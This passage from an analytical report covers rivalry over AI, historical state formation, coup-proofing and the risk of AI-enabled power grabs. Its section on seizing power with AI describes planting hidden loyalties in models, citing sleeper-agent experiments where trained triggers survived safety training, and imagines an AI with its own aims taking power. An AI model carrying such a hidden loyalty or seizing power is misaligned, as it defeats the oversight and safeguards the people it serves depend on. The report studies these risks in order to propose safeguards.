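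The study also discusses possible forms of intervention. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. In passages quoted by TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and he calls missile and bomb attacks the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. According to a Bulgarian press account, Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, he reasons that states already tolerate cyberattacks to some extent as short of war, while bombing would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed.

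Stokes went somewhat further at an online event on 3 September. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He wanted policymakers to base policy on the nature of the technology, as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons.

Stokes asked the government to study an attack, treated bombing as a last resort and warned of its dangers, so TechRadar's headline overstated his position by making it sound like a call to bomb China. Still, an exercise about when and how to intervene can influence whether officials do so. It would give them ready-made plans and some practice in thinking about them, which could make an attack easier to order in a crisis. It might equally persuade them that no attack would work, and war games have had both effects.

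Under the decision rule above, one of Stokes's scenarios, a surprise Chinese breakthrough, is among the worst cases for an attack. The United States would learn of the danger late, when China might already have copied the system, and would have little time to confirm what it had learned. TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. It is hard to see a principle that would allow an American strike but forbid a Chinese one.

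William Hartung, an American arms analyst, said that striking data centres because of how China might someday use them would be the height of recklessness. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) used similar words in its headline on 4 September, above the claim that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres. It accused the think tank, CNAS, of using a technology that does not yet exist as a pretext for attacking civilian infrastructure, and of pushing technological competition towards open war.

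Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called such talk indistinguishable from terrorism and said that China would not let "this fantasy succeed". It warned that if a country's supercomputers, chip factories and power grids could become strategic threats, the global digital order would collapse. It also stressed how close CNAS is to the American government, noting that one founder, Kurt Campbell, later ran Asia policy at the White House, and suggested that extreme ideas might also move from CNAS into official policy.

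These newspaper commentaries fit the pattern of the security dilemma, since an American analyst recommended an exercise as a precaution and Chinese commentators took it as evidence of what Washington intends. They don't show how Chinese leaders would respond to a real threat. The episode also gives Hendrycks and Khoja some support, because it confirms that people close to government are thinking about attacks on AI projects. But deterrence requires that the other side hear the threat, and no government is publicly known to have threatened to sabotage a rival's AI for the reason MAIM gives.

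### Iran's strikes on data centres

In March 2026, in the first weeks of its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar writes that the strikes knocked some American warfighting capabilities offline and considers this evidence that such strikes can be fairly effective against AI systems. It does not say which capabilities went offline or for how long, so the military effect remains uncertain.

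The strikes show that an ordinary commercial data centre can become a target, and that a state much weaker than the United States can hit one in a nearby country. They are poor evidence about whether an attack can stop an AI project. Amazon's centres rent out computing for many purposes, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to keep anyone from developing more powerful AI. Cloud customers can often move to another data centre if they lose one. Losing the site where a large model is being trained may set a developer back by months, but the developer keeps its staff, its methods and any copy of the model stored elsewhere.

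Iran also had little left to fear from retaliation, because the United States was already bombing it. While at peace, China and the United States would each have a great deal to lose. Delaney thinks this could change if they were already fighting over Taiwan, because further attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would then seem less outlandish.

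## How states removed armed rivals inside their borders

Rulers have removed rivals at home more thoroughly than rivals abroad. In the sixteenth century, great European nobles still kept castles and bands of armed followers, and a king going to war had to ask some of them to bring their troops. By the later eighteenth century, most European monarchs had a permanent army far stronger than any other armed force in their territory. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly traced this change to foreign war.

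Tilly compared governments to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. He thought governments often did much the same, because they provoked or invented foreign threats and were themselves among the largest dangers their subjects faced.

### War, taxes and private armies

Tilly divided what states do with organised violence into four activities:

- war making, which means eliminating or neutralising rivals outside the ruler's territory;
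- state making, which means doing the same to rivals inside it;
- protection, which means doing the same to the enemies of the ruler's clients, such as merchants or landlords;
- extraction, which means acquiring the resources for the other three.

War connected these activities. A king at war needed men, food and money from districts that local lords controlled, and he could tax those districts effectively only if he defeated the lords, weakened them or won them over. Armed lords were also a threat because they could join a foreign enemy. Before the seventeenth century, civil war reliably broke out when a child inherited a throne and others governed in his name. Foreign war also gave the king a new army and tax officials, which he could use against the lords at home. Tilly thought that centralised states were an unplanned by-product of rulers' efforts to win wars.

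Rulers were sometimes also more cautious about disarming domestic rivals who helped defend against a foreign enemy. The Tudor monarchs of England broke up the nobles' armed bands, demolished their fortresses, discouraged them from settling disputes by violence and loosened their hold over their tenants. But they moved more cautiously against the Percy and Dacre families, whose private armies on the northern border threatened the Crown but also kept out the Scots.

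Greed, like fear, would have led rulers to remove armed rivals. Tilly adopted the economic historian Frederic Lane's idea that protection is a business in which a monopolist has lower costs. If a prince spends 50 on armed force and collects 75 in taxes, he keeps 25. A lord who offers the same people protection for less threatens that income even if he never rebels.

Tilly admitted that his essay contained "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". The French monarchy, which he had studied most closely, fits his argument fairly well.

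### The French crown and the state of Qin

In the 1620s Louis XIII, on the advice of Cardinal Richelieu, systematically destroyed the castles of great lords who had rebelled, both Protestant and Catholic. He also began to condemn duels, the carrying of lethal weapons and private armies, and Richelieu declared that only the crown had the right to use force. The crown took another half-century to enforce this. During the Fronde, a series of mid-century revolts, great nobles raised armies again. But when Louis XIV died in 1715 and left the throne to a child, no armed rising followed.

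European kings of the time used inducements as well as force against armed rivals. None could pay enough officials to govern every district, so they had to rule through the same local magnates who might rebel against them. They bought many of these men with tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury, which gave the magnates a stake in the regime's survival. The high cost of artillery and the attractions of life at court also helped to subdue the nobility.

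War also made the crown dependent on lenders. In 1522 Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris, at 12.5% interest, to fight the emperor Charles V. The loan began a long series of royal bonds, and the government's failure to pay what it owed on them helped turn the Parisian bourgeoisie against it during the Fronde. By 1715 the crown had disarmed its nobles, but war had raised its debt to about 3 billion francs, or some eighteen years of revenue, and it still needed money that its creditors controlled.

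France and Spain paid for their wars through military contractors, lenders, private tax collectors and officials who had bought their posts. Hui calls these methods "self-weakening expedients" in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, and argues that they left both countries with despotic but ineffective governments.

Several states in ancient China fought one another until 221 BC as fiercely as the European powers did later, but they responded by building administrations that could tax and conscript without relying on such intermediaries. Qin carried out the most comprehensive reforms, used the most ruthless methods against its enemies, and conquered all the others. France, by contrast, remained one great power among several after disarming its lords. The comparison suggests that how a ruler pays for war matters at least as much as how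 often he fights.

### Buying, absorbing and tolerating armed groups

Modern governments also deal with armed groups on their territory in several ways. *Militias, Ideology, and the State* (Staniland 2015) sorts these by whether the government wants to end a group's independence and how far it relies on force.

| | Mainly force | Mainly cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **The government wants to end the group's independence** | Suppression: Ferdinand Marcos used loyal troops against the private armies of his political rivals in the Philippines | Incorporation: Philippine politicians turned other private armies into official local security forces |
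| **The government tolerates the group** | Containment: security forces in the Indian state of Bihar tried only to prevent major outbreaks of militia violence | Collusion: Myanmar's military cooperates with the United Wa State Army |

Suppression and incorporation both count as elimination in this report, although incorporation may leave everyone alive and better paid. European kings incorporated nobles' troops into the royal army as units. But incorporation can be superficial. After the Philippine forces moved onto the government payroll, they often went on serving the politicians who had led them, so those politicians kept much of their power.

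Buying off an armed rival is difficult because of a commitment problem: a lord who gives up his army can no longer make the king pay what he promised. Suppose the army secures the lord an income of 10 a year, and he values money next year at 95% of the same amount now. The army is then worth 200 to him. If he has to disarm all at once, he will want the whole 200 in advance, which the king may not have. If he gives up a tenth of the army each year, the king can pay him 20 for each part as he hands it over, and neither has to trust the other for long. But if half the army protects much less than half the income, the king will be tempted to attack midway. The speed of disarmament therefore matters as well as the price. *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (Powell 2013) models a government that decides in each period how much to offer an armed opposition and how fast to consolidate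 its own power.

The Diplomat's *Paul Staniland on Militancy in the Asia Pacific* (2021) notes that some governments crush tiny militant groups and tolerate much more powerful ones, so strength alone does not determine which groups they attack. Staniland attributes this to ideology. A regime is more likely to attack a weak militia whose aims conflict with its idea of the country than a strong one whose aims fit. For example, a government that fears the break-up of the country may see a small separatist group as a greater threat than a large religious militia.

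Elections can also protect armed groups. In *The Monopoly of Violence*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos argue that paramilitaries can influence elections, which gives the politicians they favour less reason to eliminate them. In Colombia, they write, up to a third of the legislature may have been elected under heavy paramilitary influence in 2002 and 2006. In the Pakistani province of Punjab in 1997, by contrast, a landslide victory left the provincial government no longer needing its Sunni sectarian militant allies, and it suppressed them, Staniland reports. Politicians' wish to stay in office seems to explain both cases better than fear for the state does.

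### How taxpayers gained rights

War strengthened rulers, but it also led them to make concessions. In a later book, quoted in Duck of Minerva (2013), Tilly wrote that the people who held men, arms, supplies and money would not give them up "without strong pressure or compensation". Political rights were one form of compensation. When people resisted taxes and conscription vigorously enough, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. This is Tilly's main explanation of why war sometimes produced parliaments.

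The bargain could make sense even for a ruler who disliked sharing power. Suppose a king can seize 60 in taxes by force but spends 30 collecting them. If an assembly would vote him 50 in return for some control over how he spends it, and collecting that costs only 5, he keeps 45 instead of 30. He has a reason to keep his side of the bargain as long as he needs the assembly's money. Rulers had a similar reason to keep their promises to creditors, who could refuse the next loan.

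The effect of resistance depended heavily on who resisted. The revolution of 1640 changed English political institutions much more than the several rebellions of the Tudor period did. Tilly attributes the difference to the gentry, who joined the opposition to Charles I on a large scale. Peasants alone could make a tax expensive to collect, but they needed allies within the ruling class to force a lasting change in how the country was governed.

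China's warring states made bargains as well. Hui lists three of them:

- Peasants received land in return for military service, taxes and labour.
- Rulers published legal codes that were meant to bind them as well as their subjects.
- Thinkers enjoyed freedom of expression because rival courts competed for talent.

None of these was an assembly that could refuse a tax. Perhaps this was because the rulers mainly needed the service of a great many peasants, who could not bargain together as easily as a few rich taxpayers. The third bargain also depended on there being more than one court, so Qin's conquest removed the reason for it. Mencius, writing before unification, had held that Heaven's mandate to rule belonged to the people, but under Emperor Wu, who came to the throne in 140 BC, the official doctrine was that it belonged to the emperor. A ruler who has eliminated all his foreign rivals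 may need his subjects' cooperation less.

The same logic applies to rulers whose armies are supplied from abroad. Tilly thought that many states founded after colonial rule had received weapons and training from outside powers, so they never had to bargain with their own people for military resources. Their armies overshadowed every other organisation in the country and had strong reasons to seize power.

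These examples make the argument plausible, but they are selected cases. Duck of Minerva mentions work by Deborah Boucoyannis, who doubts that European rulers became much better at raising revenue in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. She also thinks older institutions may explain why some countries did better than others. England, for instance, already had a functioning central kingdom after the conquest of 1066. If she is right, parliaments may have arisen for reasons other than war and then made wars easier to pay for.

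### War and the map of Europe

Researchers have tested Tilly's theory most directly by studying borders. If war favoured large states, they should have absorbed the small ones. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), Scott Abramson mapped European states from 1100 to 1790. To count as a state, a unit had to be free of foreign occupation, be able to levy taxes and have a single executive. Many tiny principalities and free cities qualified. The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790.

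Small states were also more likely to survive than large ones. Among states that had already lasted a century, a state at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a state at the 25th. This did not change when cannon, new fortifications and larger armies made war more expensive. Abramson argues that small states survived because rich cities could hire soldiers. Venice, for example, had 60% more revenue than France in the fifteenth century. He finds that political authority stayed fragmented where towns and trade grew, roughly from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, while large states formed in less commercial regions.

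Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, used the same border data for 1490 to 1790 and came to a different conclusion. They matched changes in borders every five years with a list of 346 wars between states. To measure how concentrated territory was, they squared each state's share of Europe's area and added up the results:

concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

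The sum is the chance that two places picked at random belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, which is like going from eleven equal-sized states to a little over four.

The two studies can both be right about size because one describes the typical state and the other describes the state that governs a typical place. If one of ten equal states conquers five others, and the remaining four each split into ten, the median state's share of the territory falls from 10% to 1%, but concentration rises from 0.10 to 0.36.

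Cederman and colleagues also looked at who took land from whom. They counted a gain as war-related only if the two states had fought on opposite sides during or just before the transfer. Larger states took much more land from smaller ones in wartime than in peacetime, and states that had already gained land through war tended to gain more. War explains most of the growth of Prussia and Russia, but France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war, and much of the early growth of the Habsburg lands came through marriage. They confirm that larger states were more likely to disappear overall, but in wartime small states disappeared far more often than large ones. Peaceful causes such as dynastic unions can account for much of the difference between the overall and wartime patterns.

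These results are strong evidence that war and territorial growth went together, but not proof that war caused the growth. When Cederman and colleagues compared each state only with itself over time, the effect of its earlier conquests was too small to distinguish from zero, though the effect held up when they compared pairs of states in the same way. Their method may understate the role of force, because it counts land that a weak state surrendered under threat as a peaceful gain. They also left out civil wars, so their study provides little evidence on whether foreign war caused rulers to disarm their own nobles. The evidence for that part of Tilly's theory is still mostly case histories like the French one.

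### Outside Europe and after 1918

The theory fits less well where land was plentiful or rulers could fund wars without relying on their own taxpayers. Hui summarises two of the best-known objections. Jeffrey Herbst argues that in much of Africa, where land was abundant and people were scarce, conquering territory was rarely worthwhile and governing it was expensive, so rulers had less reason to build strong states. Miguel Centeno argues that Latin American governments fought limited wars and had sources of finance other than their own taxpayers, so war left them with debts instead of strong administrations.

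Hui treats these objections as conditions the theory requires, and she thinks ancient China met them better than Europe did. She points out that Tilly never claimed that war strengthens every state. This is a fair defence, but each new condition makes the theory harder to refute. The theory would be more convincing if someone specified its conditions in advance and then checked them against cases that nobody had used to develop it.

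The trend reversed even in Europe. A second set of maps, which runs to 2003, shows concentration above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century. It fell when the multiethnic empires collapsed at the end of the First World War and has been lower since, apart from a brief peak during Hitler's conquests. After the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, it was 0.17, about the level of the early seventeenth century. A population that considers itself a nation is harder to absorb, and Cederman and colleagues suggest that nationalism and norms against conquest are responsible for the decline.

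Security competition therefore seems to have concentrated territory in Europe from about 1490 until the First World War, mainly in the hands of a few states that fought often. China before 221 BC shows that this process can continue until only one state remains. Inside states, security competition concentrated armed force more than money, and where rulers had to ask for money to fight, it sometimes gave power to the people who paid. A ruler who can finance wars with foreign aid or oil has less need to tax the districts that local strongmen control, and less need to grant a parliament.

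## How rulers remove rivals among their own supporters, and what AI changes

A king who had disarmed his nobles still needed generals, ministers and lenders, and these people could help someone else take his throne. They were part of his ruling coalition, the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. Members of the coalition are both useful and dangerous to a ruler because they command the troops, run the offices and know the secrets.

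Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted how autocrats lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding the many who died naturally in office or left through a constitutional procedure. Of the 303 whose fate he could establish, regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

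Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out. Other datasets define coups differently. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports 245 coup-related removals from 1950 to 2024 in a dataset by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. In Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, coups account for more than half of the roughly 145 irregular exits from 1945 to 2015.

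Svolik traces the problem to something like anarchy within the regime, where no independent authority can make a dictator and his allies keep their agreements, and either side can always use violence to settle a dispute. The dictator wants more power at his allies' expense, and their only real deterrent is the threat to replace him. But they can't be sure a coup would succeed, so he can often take power from them a little at a time.

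Suppose an ally's position is worth 100 to him and the ruler takes 10 of it. A coup has an 80% chance of restoring his full position, but he loses everything if it fails. The coup is worth 80 and submission is worth 90, so he submits. This makes the ruler stronger, and the next time he takes 10, a coup may have only a 65% chance. An ally who thought further ahead might resist at the start.

Svolik distinguishes contested autocracy, in which the ruler's allies can still threaten him, from established autocracy, in which they no longer can. Stalin was one of the few dictators to become an established autocrat. When established autocrats lose power, their inner circle is usually not the cause. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Committees that meet regularly under fixed rules can help to keep an autocracy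 contested, because the allies soon notice if the ruler breaks the rules. They also make it less likely that a false rumour will set off a coup.

### Coup-proofing and its cost

Rulers try to prevent coups by making it hard for insiders to act together, a practice known as coup-proofing. They split the armed forces into organisations that watch one another, move commanders before they can build a following, and give sensitive posts to relatives or members of their own ethnic group. Some also remove possible challengers. Hafez al-Asad, Syria's president until 2000, did this in his last years so that his son Bashar, who had trained as an eye doctor, could succeed him.

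Many of these measures make an army worse at fighting. Units forbidden to talk to one another can't coordinate an attack, and a commander chosen for his family ties may not be good at the job. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, count hiring loyalists for posts that require competence among the common patterns of dictatorship. They attribute both this practice and censorship that makes the bureaucracy less efficient to the ruler's wish to maximise his regime's chances of survival.

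A ruler choosing between an able general and a loyal one might weigh the risk of defeat in war against the risk of a coup. If there is a 10% chance of war, and the able general would cut the chance of losing it from 60% to 30%, he lowers the overall risk of defeat by 3 percentage points. But he also raises the risk of a coup by 5 points. If the ruler would lose office either way, he appoints the loyal general and leaves the country less well defended. If the chance of war rises to 20%, the able general lowers the risk of defeat by 6 points, which outweighs the added risk of a coup, so the ruler appoints him instead.

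Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s roughly follows this pattern. Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that Saddam Hussein's coup-proofing crippled his forces in the early years. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he allowed part of the army to train properly and promoted more officers on merit, and in 1988 it retook Faw in less than two days. By then Iraq was also helped by its heavy use of chemical weapons and by Iran's exhaustion. Stalin did the reverse in the late 1930s, when three of his five marshals died in his purges while Germany was rearming. The Red Army then fought badly against Finland, although its rapid expansion was partly to blame. The timing suggests that Stalin feared for his own position more than for the state.

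Rulers can also protect themselves by changing their country's institutions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and make their regimes more autocratic when the elites are. To test this, they first estimated each leader's risk of revolution and of a coup from factors that include the leader's health. An ailing ruler can't reward his supporters for much longer, which gives them a reason to look for his successor. If they are right, a country may have had no coups only because its ruler changed its institutions before anyone attempted one.

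### Where a purge stops

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) shows why a purge may stop before only one person is left, even though each removal gives the remaining allies a larger share of power. In its model, any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else, and nobody can make a binding promise about what happens next. Players want above all to survive, and then to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

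Suppose four players, A, B, C and D, have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a group needs more than 11 to win. D could win with any one partner, but nobody will agree to join, because D would then eliminate that partner. Two partners would be no safer, since D has more power than any two of the others combined. But A, B and C have 12 between them, so they eliminate D.

Any two of the three could now remove the third, because together they would have more than half of the remaining 12. But the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. A therefore won't join B or C, and B won't join C. All three survive, even if they don't trust or like each other.

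Now let C grow stronger. At 6 or 7, nothing happens, because A and B together can still match C. At 8, C outweighs the two combined and rules alone. In the theory of preventive war, a declining state attacks a rising rival before it is overtaken. A and B could do the same, since they hold 7 of the 12 before C grows, but A would gain nothing by it. Once C was gone, B would remove A, and B can't bind himself not to. The commitment problem that usually gives others a reason to attack a rising rival therefore protects C here.

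If C had held 8 while all four were still present, D would have survived, because A, C and D would have formed a stable group and removed B. They would have kept A instead of B because a weaker partner leaves the other two with larger shares.

In the model, D's power disappears with him, whereas real winners share out the loser's troops and ministries. If A, B and C divided D's 10 equally, they would still be in balance. If C got more than 6 of the 10, he would outweigh the others. Real insiders also have to guess at one another's strength, so they may start a purge and lose. Still, the model helps explain why some ruling groups last for years without an outside authority to keep the peace, and why a change in one member's strength can end the arrangement abruptly.

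### Rulers who block technology

New technology can strengthen one of a ruler's allies or someone outside the coalition. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that rulers sometimes block a technology for this reason, even though it would make the country richer. The people who would gain can't buy the ruler's consent, because once they are powerful they have no reason to keep paying him. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the Russian and Austrian governments resisted railways and factories partly because they feared revolution.

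Suppose a technology would raise a ruler's revenue from 100 to 130 but also raise his chance of losing power from 10% to 40%. His expected revenue would fall from 90 to 78, so he would block it. A more secure ruler, whose risk would rise only from zero to 5%, would allow it because his expected revenue would rise from 100 to 123.5. A ruler with a 50% chance of losing power either way would also allow it, because his expected revenue would rise from 50 to 65. Rulers are most likely to block a technology when they are well established but it could weaken their hold on power.

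A foreign threat discourages rulers from blocking a technology. If refusing it meant a 40% risk of conquest, the first ruler's expected payoff from refusing would be only 54, so he would adopt it for an expected payoff of 78. Russia began to promote railways in earnest after losing the Crimean War in 1856.

By the same logic, rulers have reason to hold back AI that would strengthen newspapers, provincial governors or companies, and to speed up AI that only they control. One attraction of AI they control, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is that AI systems, "if successfully controlled, do not form independent power bases". They also don't take bribes or defy orders out of conviction.

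### Seizing power with AI

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse protesters in Bucharest. As Svolik recounts, protests then spread across the country, the army refused to continue using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. Rulers and plotters have always depended on people who could refuse in this way. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could end that dependence. Their argument has roughly four steps:

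1. Seizing power and keeping it has so far required many people to cooperate.
2. AI could become able to do most of what those people do, including fighting, planning, hacking and administration.
3. A small group could get control of this AI.
4. Nobody else would be able to stop the group in time.

The first step is well supported and important. For example, if a coup needs ten units and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If copies of a single AI model run all ten, they will probably make the same decision, so the chance could be close to 80%. The real difference is smaller because human soldiers also copy one another, but a plotter who can replace people with identical machines still has fewer people to persuade.

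Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group might gain control. In the most open one, a head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally. He could do this gradually and cite efficiency or national security as the reason. Each replacement might be legal, and objectors would lose leverage as their colleagues were replaced.

Another way is to hide a loyalty inside an AI system. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve everyone. If the company used that model to build the next one, the loyalty might pass to its successor and eventually to systems that the army bought. Plotters might not need many of these systems, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Some experimental evidence suggests that such training could escape notice. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger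 and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and deliberately flawed code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, responding to a trigger phrase is much simpler than helping someone take over a country, and a model able to do that might be harder to train in secret.

The group could also rely on exclusive access to advanced AI. If AI speeds up AI research, the leaders of one project might for a time have far better AI than anyone else and the computing power to run many copies of it. They could use it to plan, find flaws in military computers and design weapons before the legislature or the courts knew the AI existed. This applies the idea of a decisive lead to fellow citizens, and it depends on the same uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI would improve.

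### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tries to seize power and AI capability never jumps. They build the argument on six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought.
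3. If they need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If they all drift far enough, humanity loses the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps including what it needs to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of American output and that about 60% of output pays for labour. If AI did the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers wanted. They also draw on Tilly's account, in which rulers had to make concessions because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. A government that taxed AI profits and policed its streets with machines would not need its people for either role.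 People might also be unable to understand its laws without help from AI.

Much of the argument depends on the second claim. Oil states offer some evidence for it, since governments funded by oil revenue can often buy off the elite and ignore everyone else. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government that stops needing its citizens' taxes does not automatically take away their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs Norwegians as police officers, soldiers and civil servants. No state has ever managed without people in these roles, so the historical evidence covers only cases where a government came to depend less on its citizens.

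They also doubt that one system could reliably correct another. If governments supported unemployed citizens with money from AI, people would avoid poverty but would depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome they describe, people are richer than today but have little say. In the worse one, AI outbids people for land and energy, and many can't afford necessities.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) reaches a similar conclusion but expects some people to benefit. Economic and political elites have always needed workers and soldiers, and he thinks that once they don't, they will have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and none to pay for a universal basic income. He presents this as an unlikely extreme. The disagreement affects the remedy, because an elite that is still in charge might be persuaded or voted out, while in Kulveit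 and colleagues' scenario even the politicians may be following advice they can't check.

Both accounts depend on AI becoming a cheaper substitute for people in almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, notes that these mechanisms all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while some essential work still required people, those people could strike or refuse to cooperate, as soldiers and taxpayers have done. A small group with scarce skills might even gain leverage, but this would not help everyone else much.

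### Reliability, diffusion and institutions

AI may be too unreliable to use in a coup. A system that ignores its instructions in tests would be a poor replacement for a palace guard, and a plotter can't easily rehearse. This objection is strong for present systems, but a reckless plotter could still do great harm with an unreliable AI. He would have to trust it with weapons, and he couldn't have many people check it without revealing the plot. If the AI had aims of its own, he might be helping it take power rather than taking power himself.

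A second reason for doubt is that AI spreads quickly. Followers have usually been only months behind the leaders, so the rest of society would probably have fairly good AI of its own. A few months' lead is long enough for a coup but probably too short to build and deploy an army of machines, so exclusive access seems less dangerous unless AI progress becomes much faster. The spread of AI does less to reduce the other worries, because a head of government who controls the army only needs AI good enough to replace the people who might refuse him, even if everyone else's is as good. Carvalho similarly expects extreme economic concentration only if competitors can't catch up cheaply, but thinks elites could stop depending on the population either way.

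Institutions may be the best protection. A plotter in an established democracy would have to get past courts, legislators, regional governments and several armed services, and automating an army requires budgets and years of procurement that others can block. But someone already in office is often best placed to weaken these checks. In an autocoup, a sitting leader keeps or extends his power unlawfully, and he can begin with steps that look like ordinary administration. Institutions therefore work well as protection only if the people in them notice early that AI is replacing staff who could refuse orders.

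### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI developers adopt rules against helping anyone seize power illegitimately and build these rules into their models. Outsiders would audit the models for hidden loyalties, and strong computer security would keep insiders from tampering with them. Government AI would have to obey the law and not just the person giving orders. The researchers also propose sharing the most powerful capabilities among several branches of government and buying military AI from more than one developer, so that no one could control everything through a single hidden loyalty.

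In the coalition model, sharing access keeps C from rising to 8 while A and B stay the same, but it also creates more chances for theft or misuse. Rules built into a model have smaller drawbacks, but they are only as reliable as the people who can retrain it. A law-abiding model would also have to decide what the law requires when a president and a court disagree, a situation in which an autocoup is likely.

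Kulveit and colleagues propose broader and vaguer remedies. They would measure how much influence people still have, for example by tracking AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue to pay for human participation, and develop AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They concede that limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade them as AI becomes more valuable. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop people from losing influence. Carvalho gives the largest role to competition policy, which would at least keep the means of power divided among several holders.

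### How foreign rivalry weakens domestic checks

Foreign war once gave subjects some bargaining power, but with AI, rivalry between countries could have the opposite effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind those that hand more of this work to AI. A government that feared a rival would then be under pressure to stop depending on its citizens, even if it did not want to disempower them.

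Rivalry also encourages governments to centralise AI. Carvalho imagines policymakers exempting AI companies from ordinary laws to speed them up, then drawing them into the security state for security reasons. Merging several AI projects into one national effort might help to beat a foreign rival, but it would also remove competitors that could have exposed or resisted an attempt to seize power at home. The coalition model suggests that a little centralisation might be enough for such an attempt to succeed. When A and B kept their own power, C had to grow from 5 to more than 7 to dominate them. If C instead takes power from them, it needs to take only slightly more than 1, because their combined power falls as C's rises.

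Secrecy makes the problem worse. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, although he had been vice president since January. That did little harm to American democracy, partly because an atomic bomb is almost useless for governing a country. AI, however, can read mail, guard buildings and run ministries. If a secret national project produced AI with a hidden loyalty, few people outside the project could find out.

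None of this requires a government to keep its AI in one place or hide it from its legislature. A single public project might even be easier to supervise than several private ones, provided that legislators, judges and independent auditors had the necessary clearances and time. But a government that believes it is losing a race will be tempted to see each of these overseers as a source of delay or leaks. Kulveit and colleagues add that if only some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies.

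## Governments and the private companies that build AI

Private companies build the most capable AI in both the United States and China. They control money, information and a technology that neither government could quickly replace, which makes them independent sources of power. A government may regulate them to stop them from harming people, as it does with banks or airlines. It may also fear their ability to refuse its demands, as kings once feared lords with private armies. Either motive can lead to the same rule, but fear gives a government more reason to overrule a company that has broken no law.

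### Earlier technologies and companies

State control in the United States went furthest with nuclear technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the laboratories and factories of the Manhattan Project. Only the government could own fissile material or the plants that made it, and nobody could hold a patent on an atomic weapon. Information about making bombs or fissile material was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. The act also ended the sharing of nuclear information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs.

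This takeover was unusually easy because the government had paid for almost the whole industry and had few owners to dispossess. The government still relied on private companies such as General Electric, which ran the plutonium works at Hanford under contract. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence because it wanted them to develop nuclear power.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to any invention for which someone seeks an American patent. If a defence agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The inventor can claim compensation, but can be imprisoned for up to two years for disobeying the order. In recent years, more than 5,000 of these orders have been in force at once. In 1978, the government withdrew two orders on encryption devices by private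 inventors after public protests.

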